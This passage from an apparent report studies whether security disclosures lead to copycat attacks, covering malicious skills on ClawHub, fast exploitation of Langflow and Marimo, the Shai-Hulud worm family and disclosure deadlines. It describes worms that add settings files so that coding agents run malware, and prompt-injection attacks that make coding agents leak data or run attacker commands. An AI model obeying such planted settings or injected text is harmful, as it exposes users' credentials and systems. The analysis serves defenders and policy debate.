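In late January 2026, a hacker named Jamieson O'Reilly showed how easily somebody could spread malware through ClawHub. He published a skill that promised to help people think like Elon Musk. It did no harm, but displayed a message to its users saying that they had been hacked. ClawHub showed each skill's download count, so O'Reilly also wrote a script that added 4,000 fake downloads to make his look trustworthy. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* describes this and two other attacks that he wrote up in long posts on X.

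O'Reilly's demonstration was probably around 26 January, although 404 Media doesn't give the date. The first known uploads of ClawHavoc, the first large malware campaign on ClawHub, are dated 27 to 29 January. These dates are consistent with criminals having read O'Reilly's posts and copied him, but they don't prove it.

Koi (2026), a security company, described the ClawHavoc campaign after checking all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. An OpenClaw agent did much of the analysis and narrates the report, and the Koi researcher working with it validated every finding himself. Koi found 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to ClawHavoc. It classed three of the other six as a separate campaign, but these downloaded malware from the same server as the 335, so one group may have been behind 338 of the 341.

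Some accounts give a total of 1,184 malicious skills rather than Koi's 341, mainly because the two counts cover different sets of skills. Koi counted 341 when ClawHub was small and growing very fast. By 16 February, the registry had more than 10,700 skills and Koi's count had risen to 824. A count that continues for longer will be higher, especially if it includes skills that ClawHub has already removed. The larger total therefore doesn't mean that Koi missed two-thirds of the campaign.

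The methods of ClawHavoc and O'Reilly have little in common:

- **Number of skills.** O'Reilly published one skill with a joke name. The campaign used hundreds, many with the same few names followed by random letters and digits, and aimed them at people looking for cryptocurrency tools, YouTube downloaders and similar things.
- **Gaining trust.** O'Reilly faked his download count. ClawHavoc relied on professional-looking documentation and on names that resembled ClawHub's own program. Koi doesn't mention fake downloads.
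- **Running the attack.** O'Reilly's message appeared when somebody used the skill. ClawHavoc's malware was a fake requirement that people had to install first. The Mac version was a password stealer that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month.

O'Reilly's work and the attacks both involved uploading a malicious skill to a registry that didn't check uploads. Attackers didn't need O'Reilly's work to think of this. Koi had already seen criminals do the same with npm packages, browser extensions and code editor extensions. Anyone who published a harmless skill on ClawHub would also have noticed that nobody reviewed it.

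The dates make copying even less likely. A copycat who started on 26 January would have had at most a few days to rent the malware, set up a server, choose the disguises and write the first skills. This was possible, since a coding agent could have written the documentation in minutes. But The Hacker News reports that ClawHub accepted uploads only from GitHub accounts at least a week old. If that rule already applied in January, the accounts behind uploads on 27 January existed before O'Reilly's demonstration. This is only weak evidence against copying, because criminals often have old accounts available.

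A simpler explanation for the timing is that OpenClaw became hugely popular in January, under its earlier names Clawdbot and Moltbot. A sudden crowd of new users attracts both researchers who want to warn them and criminals who want to rob them, so the two groups would have arrived in the same week even if neither had heard of the other.

The people behind ClawHavoc may still have seen O'Reilly's posts. Reuse of his script for faking downloads or of phrases from his skill would suggest that they had, but nobody has reported either. The only known link between his posts and ClawHavoc is that they appeared close together in time.

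O'Reilly's warning didn't prevent much either. He told 404 Media that he had contributed fixes and that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had responded well and started fixing things. Hundreds of malicious skills still reached ClawHub within days. Steinberger later added a button for reporting skills and a rule that hides a skill after more than three people report it. The registry's openness was more a design weakness than a bug, and a few days was too little time to change how the registry worked.

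Koi's report might have inspired copycats too, since it contained the full list of skill names, the false installation instructions and the server addresses. Over about the next two weeks, the number of malicious skills that Koi knew of more than doubled, but the registry nearly quadrupled. The 483 additional malicious skills were equal to about 6% of the roughly 7,800 additional skills, whereas 12% of the skills in the original audit were malicious. This comparison is crude because ClawHub was deleting skills at the same time, but the increase doesn't look like a wave of copycats. Koi also reported that ClawHavoc itself had kept expanding, which accounts for some of the additional malicious skills.

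### Langflow and Marimo: attacks within a day

The fastest attacks were on Langflow and Marimo, two tools that people run on servers. Langflow lets people build AI agents by connecting blocks on a screen, and Marimo is a notebook for writing and running Python code in a browser. Neither is a coding agent or a plugin for one, but they appeal to attackers for similar reasons, since both run code and their servers often hold passwords and access keys. Each had a flaw that let a stranger run commands on the server without logging in.

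The first-hand reports are *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), on Langflow, and *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026), both by Sysdig, which sells software for detecting attacks. Within hours of each advisory, Sysdig set up honeypots running the vulnerable versions.

| | Langflow | Marimo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory published (UTC) | 17 March 2026, 20:05 | 8 April 2026, 21:50 |
| First attack seen (UTC) | 18 March, 16:04 | 9 April, 07:31 |
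| Delay | 19 hours 59 minutes | 9 hours 41 minutes |
| Attackers seen | Six internet addresses in 48 hours, possibly only two operators | One address in 12 hours |
| Official release with a fix | Still none on 26 March | Version 0.23.0 |

In both cases an attacker then collected credentials. The Marimo attacker took less than three minutes to copy the fake ones that Sysdig had planted.

Sysdig stated in both reports that no public proof of concept existed and that the attackers had built their exploits from the advisory's description. This is misleading for Langflow, because OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026) preserves the advisory as it stood 11 minutes after publication, and it already contained a complete working demonstration with commands ready to paste. Sysdig seems to have meant that nobody had published exploit code separately. Because of the demonstration, the Langflow advisory belongs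 with proofs of concept on the five-step scale.

It is less clear whether the Marimo advisory included exploit code before the first attack. Raj, Kennedy and Staicu (2026) write in *Root in One Request* that the advisory "contains a full proof of concept", and NIST, the US standards agency, tags it as an exploit in its vulnerability database. The copy in GCVE's *GHSA-2679-6MX9-H9XC* (2026) also includes the code, but that copy was last changed more than 11 hours after the first attack, so the code could have been added later.

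Whether a proof of concept was public may not have mattered. Marimo's built-in terminal lacked a password check, so an attacker only had to connect to the right address. Sysdig points out that there was no exploit to write. Once the advisory had named the address and the missing check, a demonstration could save an attacker a few minutes at most. For a flaw this simple, an advisory that describes the problem is almost as useful to an attacker as a proof of concept.

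### Whether the attackers used the advisories

An attack within hours of publication looks like strong evidence that publication caused it. If someone had discovered the Langflow flaw independently at a random time during the year, the chance of their first attack falling in the 20 hours after the advisory would have been about 0.2%.

However, Sysdig didn't have its honeypots running before the advisories. If attackers had already been secretly exploiting the flaws, they would also have found the new honeypots within hours, so the short delays alone don't prove that the attacks began after disclosure. The study by Arora and colleagues avoided this problem because its honeypots were recording traffic before the flaws became public.

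The evidence is better for Langflow. The scanning program created a test workflow on each target, with the flaw's CVE number in the workflow's name. An attacker who had found the flaw independently would have had no reason to know that number, so whoever wrote the program had almost certainly read the disclosure or something based on it. The program also created an empty workflow before sending its code, as the demonstration in the advisory did, but this is weaker evidence because the flaw itself partly determines the steps.

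The Marimo attack left no comparable trace, and the flaw didn't have a CVE number yet. The attacker first ran a short script to check that the attack worked, then explored the server by hand. The attacker most likely worked from the advisory, but the evidence for this is mostly the timing. Sysdig suggests, based on the attack's speed, that attackers are using AI to turn advisories into exploits. That may be true in general, but this flaw took so little work to exploit that a person could easily have done it in under ten hours.

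The Langflow attackers may also have had an earlier hint. *depthfirst Finds Unauthenticated RCE in Langflow* (Levin, 2026) announced a similar flaw in the same part of the program on 10 February, five weeks before the advisory, but described the problem as if it had already gone away. It is uncertain whether this was the same flaw. If it was, the delay before the attacks should be counted from 10 February, not from the advisory, and is much longer than 20 hours.

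Even so, the two cases are the best evidence here that publication can lead to attacks almost immediately. They also show that official catalogs can list a flaw well after attacks on it begin. The US catalog of exploited flaws added Langflow on 25 March, according to SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list* (2026). It added Marimo on 23 April. Using that date for the Marimo attack would place it 15 days after disclosure instead of ten hours.

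### What a shorter advisory would have changed

The Langflow disclosure was risky because it included working code before a finished fix was available. Langflow's developers released version 1.8.2 soon afterward and claimed in the release notes that it fixed the flaw, but Engelberg and Ouzan (2026) showed in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017* that it didn't. On 26 March, nine days after the advisory, the only fix was in a test version. Careful users could install that version, shut Langflow down or block access to it from the internet. In terms of the earlier inequality, publication raised the chance of attack while the share of protected users could rise only slowly.

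Leaving out the demonstration would probably have delayed some attackers, though perhaps not by much. Users needed to know the vulnerable address to block it, but publishing it also showed attackers where to look. Users had less need for the description of how the flaw worked, and even less for the ready-made commands.

But the commands did help defenders in one way. Engelberg and Ouzan ran the public proof of concept against version 1.8.2 and found that it was still vulnerable, contrary to the release notes, GitHub's database and the US vulnerability database. Without that test, users might have trusted the false fix for longer. Langflow's maintainers could have kept most of this benefit by giving the code privately to a few security companies, but they would have had to think of it in advance, and Engelberg and Ouzan might not have been on the list.

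The Marimo advisory had a smaller mistake that also hurt defenders. It listed 0.20.4 as the last vulnerable version, but all versions before 0.23.0 were vulnerable. Someone running a version in between could have read the advisory and not updated.

To see how many Marimo servers were still open after the disclosure, Raj and colleagues tried to connect to the unprotected terminal at 186 internet addresses, without running any commands. Thirty (16%) accepted the connection. Some of the other 156 may not have been updated either, because Marimo offers the terminal only when users can edit the notebook. Nobody had made the same measurement before publication, so there's no way to tell how many owners acted because of the advisory.

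These attacks are a poor guide to how fast a copycat plugin would do damage. Attackers can target an internet-facing server at any time without its owner doing anything, and a scanning program can try thousands of servers in a day, whereas someone who copies a malicious skill has to wait for developers to install it. The agent plugins most like these servers are tool servers that accept connections from the internet, and a detailed advisory about one of those could lead to attacks just as quickly.

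### The disclosures that nobody writes about

All of these incidents became known because an attack occurred. Sysdig wrote about Langflow and Marimo because attacks came quickly, and it didn't list the advisories that weren't followed by attacks on its honeypots. We therefore can't tell from its two reports how often such advisories lead to an attack within a day. If Sysdig watched four AI tools that spring, the rate would be 50%, but if it watched 100, the rate would be 2%.

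Researchers' work on attacks gets more attention when real attacks follow it. O'Reilly published three attacks on OpenClaw, and people discuss the one with the malicious skill because a campaign followed it. If nobody copied the other two, articles are unlikely to report that.

Copying can also go unnoticed. Bargury investigated the Cline attack because of the unauthorized release on 17 February. If Cline had revoked the right token, there would have been no release and perhaps no investigation. The issue of 28 January would have remained a deleted post labeled "user error", and Khan's disclosure would look like an unqualified success. Attacks that a warning prevented are even harder to find because there is nothing to investigate.

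A fairer test would start from disclosures rather than attacks. Somebody could list every advisory and demonstration about AI tools published in a given month, note how much detail each one contained, and check six months later whether attacks had followed. Honeypots would have to be running before publication, which is possible if researchers coordinate with honeypot operators. We would learn more about the risk of publishing from twenty disclosures with no known attacks than from another account of an attack within hours.

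## What followed when malware source code was released

Complete malware is the highest of the five levels of detail, so copycats should be easiest to find after somebody publishes it. Attackers reused the code in each case below, sometimes within days. It is harder to tell how many later attacks came from new people, because the publishers were usually criminals who kept attacking or had reasons to hide.

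### Mirai and Hidden Tear

Mirai took over webcams, routers and video recorders by trying common passwords, then used them to flood websites with traffic. One of its creators, Paras Jha, posted the source code on a criminal forum on 30 September 2016. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases* confirms this and adds that other criminals have since used variants of Mirai.

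After Mirai's source code was released, copycats could do great damage without improving it. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues analyzed 1,028 samples of the malware and found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with each other. Many operators had changed the malware's password list, but the altered lists all descended from the one in the released code. By one rough measure of size, the largest group was a copycat whose operator seems to have used the code almost unchanged. Three weeks after the release, this group attacked Dyn, a company whose servers helped browsers find sites such as Netflix and Twitter. Another group, which kept adding passwords, ranked only 19th in size.

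The 33 groups may not be 33 different operators, and the malware had already been changing before the release. Antonakakis and colleagues also selected most of their samples by searching for text from the published code. So we can't tell from their collection how many of these attackers would otherwise have used different malware, such as the older BASHLITE, which also broke into devices by guessing passwords.

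Hidden Tear is closer to a researcher's publication. Utku Sen, a Turkish hacker, released it in August 2015 to teach beginners about ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Sen's code encrypted only a test folder, and he had weakened the encryption so that victims could recover their files without paying. SecurityWeek's *Educational Ransomware Abused by Cybercriminals* (2016) describes a version, on a Paraguayan website, that demanded about $500.

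Since Sen wrote Hidden Tear himself, criminals who used its code must have got it, directly or indirectly, from his release. In Securelist's *Hidden tear and its spin offs*, a researcher at the security company Kaspersky reported 24 additional samples. Many were poorly made, including some that pointed to a placeholder address where no server could answer and others that never saved the key needed to restore the files. People who make such mistakes probably couldn't have written ransomware themselves, so Sen's code gave them real help. But few of the samples turned up in the wild, and the copycats hadn't fixed the weak encryption, so victims could often recover their files for free.

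Sen's precautions had limits. The Paraguayan version saved its key in a text file and then encrypted that file too, so even victims who paid might not have got their data back. Yonathan Klijnsma, a security researcher who had asked GitHub to remove the project, objected that by explaining the weakness, Sen had also told criminals what to fix. Sen eventually withdrew the code after malware makers blackmailed him, according to SecurityWeek's *Variants Spawn From Hidden Tear Ransomware*, but the variants were already circulating.

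### The release of Shai-Hulud

Shai-Hulud is a worm that spreads itself by stealing developers' credentials and using them to publish infected versions of their software packages, mostly on npm. It first appeared in September 2025, and by spring 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP was attacking developers with it. Akamai (2026) reports that the group started a new wave of attacks on 11 May and that the source code appeared on GitHub the next day. The code came with instructions for using it. GitHub removed it soon afterward, but other users had already forked it.

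Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026) compared the released code with earlier reports about TeamPCP and found 19 of the group's 22 known techniques. Its table lists only 18, apparently because the text also counts one that the new code replaces with a different method. By either count, the release was the group's working malware rather than a reduced demonstration version.

At least six later attacks have some connection to the worm, but the evidence varies a lot.

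| Date in 2026 | Attack | Connection to the worm | Who was responsible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-May | One npm package | Direct copy with a new server and encryption key | Probably an outsider |
| 19 May | 639 malicious versions of AntV packages | Same malware family | Attributed to TeamPCP |
| About 1 June | Miasma | Similar code with new names and some new features | Disputed |
| 4 August | ChainDrop | Same backup method for finding its server | Unconfirmed |
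| 7 September | Four npm packages | Exactly the same file as in the AntV attack | Unknown |
| 6 November (reported) | A Ruby package | Similar behavior | Unknown |

The mid-May package is the best example of a copycat attack. SecurityWeek's *First Shai-Hulud Worm Clones Emerge* describes an attacker who published four malicious npm packages, one of which contained the worm. The worm encrypts the data it steals so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it. An outsider therefore has to replace TeamPCP's key to read the stolen data, and this attacker had done so. The released kit included tools for disguising the code, but the attacker hadn't disguised it, which also suggests someone less experienced than TeamPCP.

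The release probably helped this attacker only a little. The three other packages contained different malware, so the attacker could already steal data without Shai-Hulud. The worm mainly added the ability to spread. The four packages together had about 2,600 downloads a week, which is very few by npm's standards.

### Miasma and the second release

Miasma did much more damage. On 1 June, attackers published 96 malicious versions of 32 Red Hat packages. They hit another 57 npm packages two days later, and on 5 June GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories that the campaign had reached. On 9 June, someone published what appears to be Miasma's own source code. These dates come from Dataminr (2026), a company that tracks security threats.

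Researchers at the security company Wiz thought that Miasma derived from the released code. Most of the changes they saw were cosmetic, such as replacing names from the novel *Dune* with names from Greek mythology. The worm could also now encrypt itself differently for each infection, and it had new functions for collecting cloud credentials. The similarity is good evidence that Miasma is based on Shai-Hulud, but it does little to identify who made Miasma, because TeamPCP had the code before anyone else and could have made the same changes.

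Dataminr leans toward a separate attacker. Miasma communicates with its operator differently and has a wider range of targets, and the note accompanying its source code mentions TeamPCP as an inspiration for publishing it. The note is weak evidence, since TeamPCP could have written it to mislead investigators. If there was a separate attacker, Miasma is a serious copycat attack that began within three weeks of the release, and its author also copied the decision to publish the source code.

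The published Miasma code is unfinished. SafeDep's *Inside the Miasma Software Supply Chain Attack Toolkit* found notes in the code that describe several ways of spreading as untested and the functions for stealing Google and Microsoft cloud credentials as not working. Anyone who downloads it would still have to repair and test those parts.

### Later variants

In August, ChainDrop spread through npm after attackers took over the GitHub account of a developer who maintained two widely used packages. StepSecurity (2026) counted 444 packages infected in under four hours. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* cites a later count of 868. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) calls ChainDrop a variant of the Shai-Hulud family.

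Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) found that ChainDrop searches GitHub for a particular phrase if it can't reach its server in the usual way. Datadog Security Labs had found the same phrase in the code released in May. Two programmers wouldn't choose that phrase independently, so ChainDrop's author must have had the code or a description of it.

TechRadar places ChainDrop among the copycats, but Integrity360 (2026) says that any link to TeamPCP is unconfirmed. Comparing the worm's encryption keys with those from TeamPCP's earlier attacks could help settle this, but Elastic's analysis doesn't include that comparison. If the keys were the same, an outsider could not have read the stolen data, which would point to the original group or a very careless copycat. New keys would be consistent with either the original group or a copycat.

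The September attack didn't require the source code. Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports that the malware had the same hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, as the file used in the AntV attack in May. Every build from the released source is slightly different, so an identical hash means somebody reuploaded the old file. Anyone who had kept a copy could have done this. Corgea (2026) notes that the four packages were available only briefly.

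The only known link between the Ruby package and the released worms is similar behavior. *Shai-Hulud Descendant Surfaces in Malicious Ruby Gem That Steals Credentials* (Pandya, 2026) describes a worm that tampers with AI coding tools and can delete a victim's files if the victim revokes a stolen GitHub token. Both released worms do these things. The attacker could have built on either worm's code, and Miasma's already included functions for infecting Ruby packages. The attacker could also have imitated the worms after reading about them.

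### The route through coding agents' settings

These worms can persist in a project after the infected package is gone. Coding agents and code editors read settings files in a project's folder, and those settings can make them run a command whenever a session starts. The worm uses a stolen GitHub token to add such settings to the victim's repositories. The next developer to open one of those repositories may run the malware without having installed an infected package. Although the settings file isn't strictly a plugin, the attack exploits the same trust in other people's files.

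TeamPCP's released code did this for Claude Code and the editor VS Code. Miasma's code lists many more tools. Dataminr counts 15 coding agents and SafeDep counts 13, apparently because Dataminr includes two that the code handles separately. But in the attacks of 5 June, Dataminr could confirm only four added files, which affected Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI. The longer list may show what Miasma's developers planned to target more than what they had tested.

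It is unclear whether TeamPCP got the idea from researchers. Datadog called the route new, but it was comparing the code with earlier reports about TeamPCP, not with all research on coding agents. Researchers may well have described it earlier. TeamPCP wouldn't have needed their work, though, because running a command at the start of a session is an ordinary feature described in the product's manual. VS Code's similar feature was another obvious model.

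Datadog, Elastic and OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* all describe the route, but none reports a telltale detail like the invented package name in the Cline case. No one has shown a link to a researcher's publication.

Where attackers got the idea matters less for attacks after 12 May, because anyone who reused the code got this function with it. ChainDrop still used the route in August, as OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026) also records. Miasma's author added other agents, and could have learned how their settings work from manuals, published research or a coding agent. Nobody has established which.

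### A contest and a possible alibi

When Shai-Hulud's source code was released, TeamPCP and the criminal forum BreachForums announced a contest with cash rewards for using the worm, according to SecurityWeek's *TeamPCP Ups the Game, Releases Shai-Hulud Worm’s Source Code*. To win, participants had to prove they had broken in and cause as much damage as possible to software that depended on their target. The money or attention may have drawn attackers who would have ignored the code by itself. Because the contest and the code arrived together, their effects can't be separated. Mirai suggests a prize isn't necessary, since its code attracted many users without a reported contest.

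The release also came during a wave of attacks. ReversingLabs (2026) counted more than 150 compromised packages in attacks that had started the day before. TeamPCP would probably have continued anyway, so Shai-Hulud attacks could have increased after 12 May without any copycats. For example, the AntV attack came a week after the release, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits Hundreds of npm Packages in AntV Ecosystem* reports that StepSecurity attributed the wider activity to TeamPCP.

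TeamPCP may have wanted copycats as cover. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo suggested to ReversingLabs that TeamPCP released the code so that nobody could definitively link the group to later attacks. Jha's plea agreement states that he posted Mirai's code for a similar reason, to create plausible deniability, according to eWeek's *Mirai IoT Botnet Creators Plead Guilty for Roles in Cyber-Attacks*. If TeamPCP had the same motive, some of the supposed copycat attacks may be its own.

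Investigators who recognize Shai-Hulud's code may also make the opposite mistake and blame TeamPCP for somebody else's attack. OX Security ran into this problem almost immediately. An account named on a fork of the released code had proposed changes to make the worm run on another operating system. OX suspected a connection to TeamPCP, mainly because both seemed to like cats, but couldn't tell whether the account's owner was a member of the group or a stranger.

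This leaves one small attack in May that very probably came from an outsider, and one large campaign, Miasma, that may also have come from one. The release led to copying, but the available evidence isn't enough to attribute the whole series of attacks to it.

### What defenders gained from the code

Source code is much easier to read than the scrambled version that attackers distribute. Datadog pointed out that defenders can use the worm's list of more than 100 places to look for passwords and keys to decide what to protect. The code also confirmed that each build produces a different file. Searching for known hashes therefore works badly against new versions, so defenders have to look for what the worm does instead.

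The most useful discovery was probably a program that the worm can install after stealing a GitHub token. The program keeps checking whether the token still works, and deletes the owner's files if they revoke it. Revoking stolen tokens is normally one of the first things a victim should do, so people needed to know to remove the program first. Datadog says earlier reports on TeamPCP hadn't described it. Once a researcher had found it, a two-sentence advisory was enough to warn everyone.

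Security companies can also use the code for testing. SafeDep wanted the source of Miasma to check whether its protective software would stop Miasma's techniques. Antonakakis and colleagues had used Mirai's source to develop their measurements.

But defenders had already learned most of TeamPCP's techniques from captured malware, as the overlap in Datadog's comparison shows. Researchers at Akamai had also worked out how Mirai communicated with its servers before its code was public. The releases saved defenders time and revealed a few surprises, but they gave less capable attackers a complete working system. They seem to have helped attackers more than defenders, although nobody has measured either effect.

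Defenders also have to use what they know. When the old file returned in September, it got past npm's new scanner, even though its hash had been public for months and several companies had described the malware.

### Why researchers' write-ups are different

These cases can't be used to estimate how many copycats follow an ordinary security article. TeamPCP published a whole system that had already worked against real companies, with instructions, then encouraged people to attack with it. Someone who has only read a description of a technique would still have to build most of the attack. The experiment by Dang and colleagues showed that even published proofs of concept often need repairs.

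The comparison with malicious skills is even weaker. Shai-Hulud's source code saves an attacker from writing a program that steals many kinds of credentials, publishes packages and hides its traffic. Malicious skills are much easier to write, so a complete sample would usually save an attacker far less work.

Hidden Tear is the best guide for a researcher considering releasing complete malware. Its author meant well and attached a warning, but criminals used the code anyway. Weaknesses the author had built into the code reduced the harm. Building weaknesses into a malicious skill would be harder, because a reader can see and change most of what the skill does.

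Researchers can also make malware easier to find without publishing any of it. In its article on the Shai-Hulud release, OX Security gave readers a link and a search phrase for finding new copies of the code on GitHub. These could help defenders report the copies, but they were just as useful to anyone who wanted to download one before GitHub removed it. OX could have sent the link only to GitHub and other security companies.

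## Disclosure policies and practitioners' arguments

Organizations that report many software flaws have written rules on when to publish them. These policies don't measure how many attacks follow a disclosure, but they show what experienced people choose to do, and most explain why. Two well-known policies changed in November 2026 because AI models had become so good at finding flaws. The rules work best for fixable bugs, but researchers who study coding agents often find problems that don't fit the rules.

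### Current deadlines

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a disclosure deadline of 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software. Its deadline is 90 days, but will be much shorter for flaws reported from January 2027. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) has no deadline, and OpenAI usually publishes only if the vendor agrees.

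| Organization | Time before publication | If attackers are already using the flaw | Extra wait for full details after a patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Probably sooner, with no set period | None stated |
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | 7 days | None |
| Anthropic | 90 days; for reports from 1 January 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others | 7 days | 45 days, falling to 30 |
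| OpenAI | No set period | May publish without the vendor's consent | None stated |

OpenAI may also publish without consent if it can't reach the vendor or the vendor hasn't acted diligently. This lets it judge each case separately, but a vendor that wants to delay has no fixed deadline. The other three make exceptions too. For example, CERT/CC allows more time when a fix requires changing a technical standard, and Project Zero has made five exceptions in 12 years.

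Anthropic asks for more patience from people who find flaws in its own systems. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* tells them not to publish until the company gives written notice, and it sets no deadline for that notice. The policy also says that Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing.

### Why the deadlines are getting shorter

In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) explains why Project Zero changed its disclosure schedule. AI makes it more likely that an attacker will find the same flaw during the embargo, and attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Project Zero also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate over each one.

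Vendors told Project Zero that cutting the deadline immediately could expose users to flaws before anyone had time to fix them. They might also have to fix the flaws Project Zero reported ahead of more serious ones, and some might stop trying to meet the deadlines. Project Zero therefore decided to shorten the deadline in stages. CERT/CC is more skeptical of short deadlines. It calls 45 days "pretty tough" for a large organization and doubts that a shorter period would help, although its policy doesn't discuss AI.

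Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether to delay publishing details after a patch is released. Project Zero used to wait 30 days after a patch, but now it publishes at its 90-day deadline regardless of when the patch came out. Users therefore have 43 days to install a patch released on day 47, but only five days if it is released on day 85. Silvanovich argues that the old wait created a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic is keeping a 30-day wait so that users can update first.

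Anthropic's choice seems better for people who are slow to install updates. AI can rebuild exploits from patches, but published details would still help attackers who don't have a strong AI model. Silvanovich herself calls instant exploitation a "reasonable, though imperfect" model of how attackers behave.

Project Zero gives every flaw the same deadline because severity doesn't affect the chance that an attacker will find it, while Anthropic will give vendors less time for serious flaws. Expected harm depends on both the chance of an attack and the damage it would do, so the shorter deadline makes sense if vendors do fix serious flaws faster.

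Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different people are finding the same flaws more often, but gives no figure. Many maintainers are already struggling. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Many of the others were probably still within the deadline, but some serious ones were overdue, and Anthropic is giving their maintainers 30 more days. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that the overdue flaws had already gone unpatched past a deadline three times as long as the new one.

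VulnCheck complained in June that Anthropic hadn't published ten findings that were past its own deadline. Deadlines put less pressure on vendors if the finder doesn't enforce them. But publishing a large batch of unfixed flaws could do a lot of damage, so a shorter deadline is only useful if maintainers can also work faster. Anthropic says it will include a patch or workaround with its reports where possible.

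Soon after Project Zero reports a flaw, it also publishes an announcement that gives only the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline, according to *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier, 2025). Willis (2025) explained that fixes are often slow to reach users because other companies first have to add them to their own products. An early announcement gives those companies notice to prepare. The announcement reveals less than the rumors that helped Madhavapeddy's agents, which indicated what the bug was about.

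### The EU reporting duty

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) notes that the law covers apps and computer programs. It should therefore cover a coding agent sold in the EU. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, explains that organizations supporting open-source software have a similar duty if they are involved in developing the product.

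Manufacturers have 24 hours after learning that a vulnerability is being actively exploited to send an early warning, and 72 hours to send a fuller report. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. Markovic (2026) confirms in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the reporting website is running.

The word "disclosure" in the newspaper's headline could mislead readers, because these reports go to ENISA and national security teams, not the public. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a national team can delay passing a report to other countries for a good security reason.

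The law does not set when researchers can publish, and a harmless proof of concept doesn't trigger the duty to report a flaw. The law also does little about malicious skills that exploit no flaw, unless a skill causes a severe incident affecting the product's own security. But a researcher who sees real attacks on a coding agent can trigger the 24-hour reporting deadline by giving the vendor the evidence.

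### When the vendor says the behavior is intended

A deadline achieves little if the vendor doesn't think there is anything to fix. In December 2025, the AI security company Mindgard told Cursor about what it considered a critical flaw. If a repository contained a certain kind of malicious program, Cursor would run it without warning as soon as a developer opened the folder. Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* reports that more than six months and nearly 200 releases later, Cursor hadn't fixed the flaw or publicly acknowledged it. Mindgard had published the details by then.

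Cursor responded through the news site Dark Reading. According to Mindgard, Cursor said the problem was outside both its bug bounty program and its definition of a security issue. Under what it called "shared responsibility", customers have to judge which repositories, tools and instructions are safe to use. Cursor recommended a setting called Workspace Trust for people working with unfamiliar code. It also admitted it should have told Mindgard its decision directly.

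Mindgard replied that developers often open unfamiliar repositories to check whether they are safe. Makers of other programming tools had treated the same mistake as a flaw, fixed it and given it a CVE number. Workspace Trust is off by default, and its restricted mode disables Cursor's AI features. Mindgard also said Cursor hadn't shown that the setting would stop this attack.

Cursor's argument is reasonable for tools and instructions that a developer deliberately gives an agent. It is much weaker for opening a folder, because people can't take responsibility for running a program they don't know they are running. Full disclosure gave users a chance to protect themselves and got an answer from Cursor, but it hadn't produced a fix by the time Mindgard wrote. Publicity worked better with Cline, which had also left a private report unanswered.

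An advisory telling users to open only repositories they trusted would have revealed less. But attackers might have guessed the rest, since other tools had made the same mistake.

In August 2025, Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, published a report on a different AI security problem every day. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) summarizes the first 15, most of them about coding agents. Three were about Devin, three about Google's Jules, two about OpenHands, and one each about ChatGPT, Codex, Cursor, Amp, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and an Anthropic tool server. The usual danger was that a prompt injection could make the agent send out private data or run an attacker's commands.

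Amp's developers had fixed their problem. Willison lists CVE numbers for the Cursor and Copilot flaws, which suggests that somebody had accepted them as bugs. He doesn't give the status of each of the other 12, but writes that an "alarming number" of vendors had failed to fix a problem within 90 or 120 days. In most of these cases, a fix would have made the product much less useful.

The series put many vendors under public pressure and let users compare products, but it also gave attackers a list of weak points. The general idea of prompt injection was already well known, so Rehberger would have helped attackers mainly by showing which products it worked on and how. He had used one of his OpenHands attacks against an Anthropic agent ten months earlier, so other vendors don't necessarily learn from a published attack, even when attackers can.

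If a vendor rejects a report, the flaw may go without a CVE number. CERT/CC can assign one to an eligible flaw when the vendor declines, but a design weakness may not be eligible if the vendor has documented the behavior. For example, one contributor to *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* quotes Cursor as saying that its agent can read files without asking the user "by design", as its security documentation explains.

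### The argument over embargoes

The discussion in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* took place on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source software security. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates reports for several large projects, asked whether AI-discovered flaws were still worth keeping secret. He was tempted to assume that anyone could find them with the same tools.

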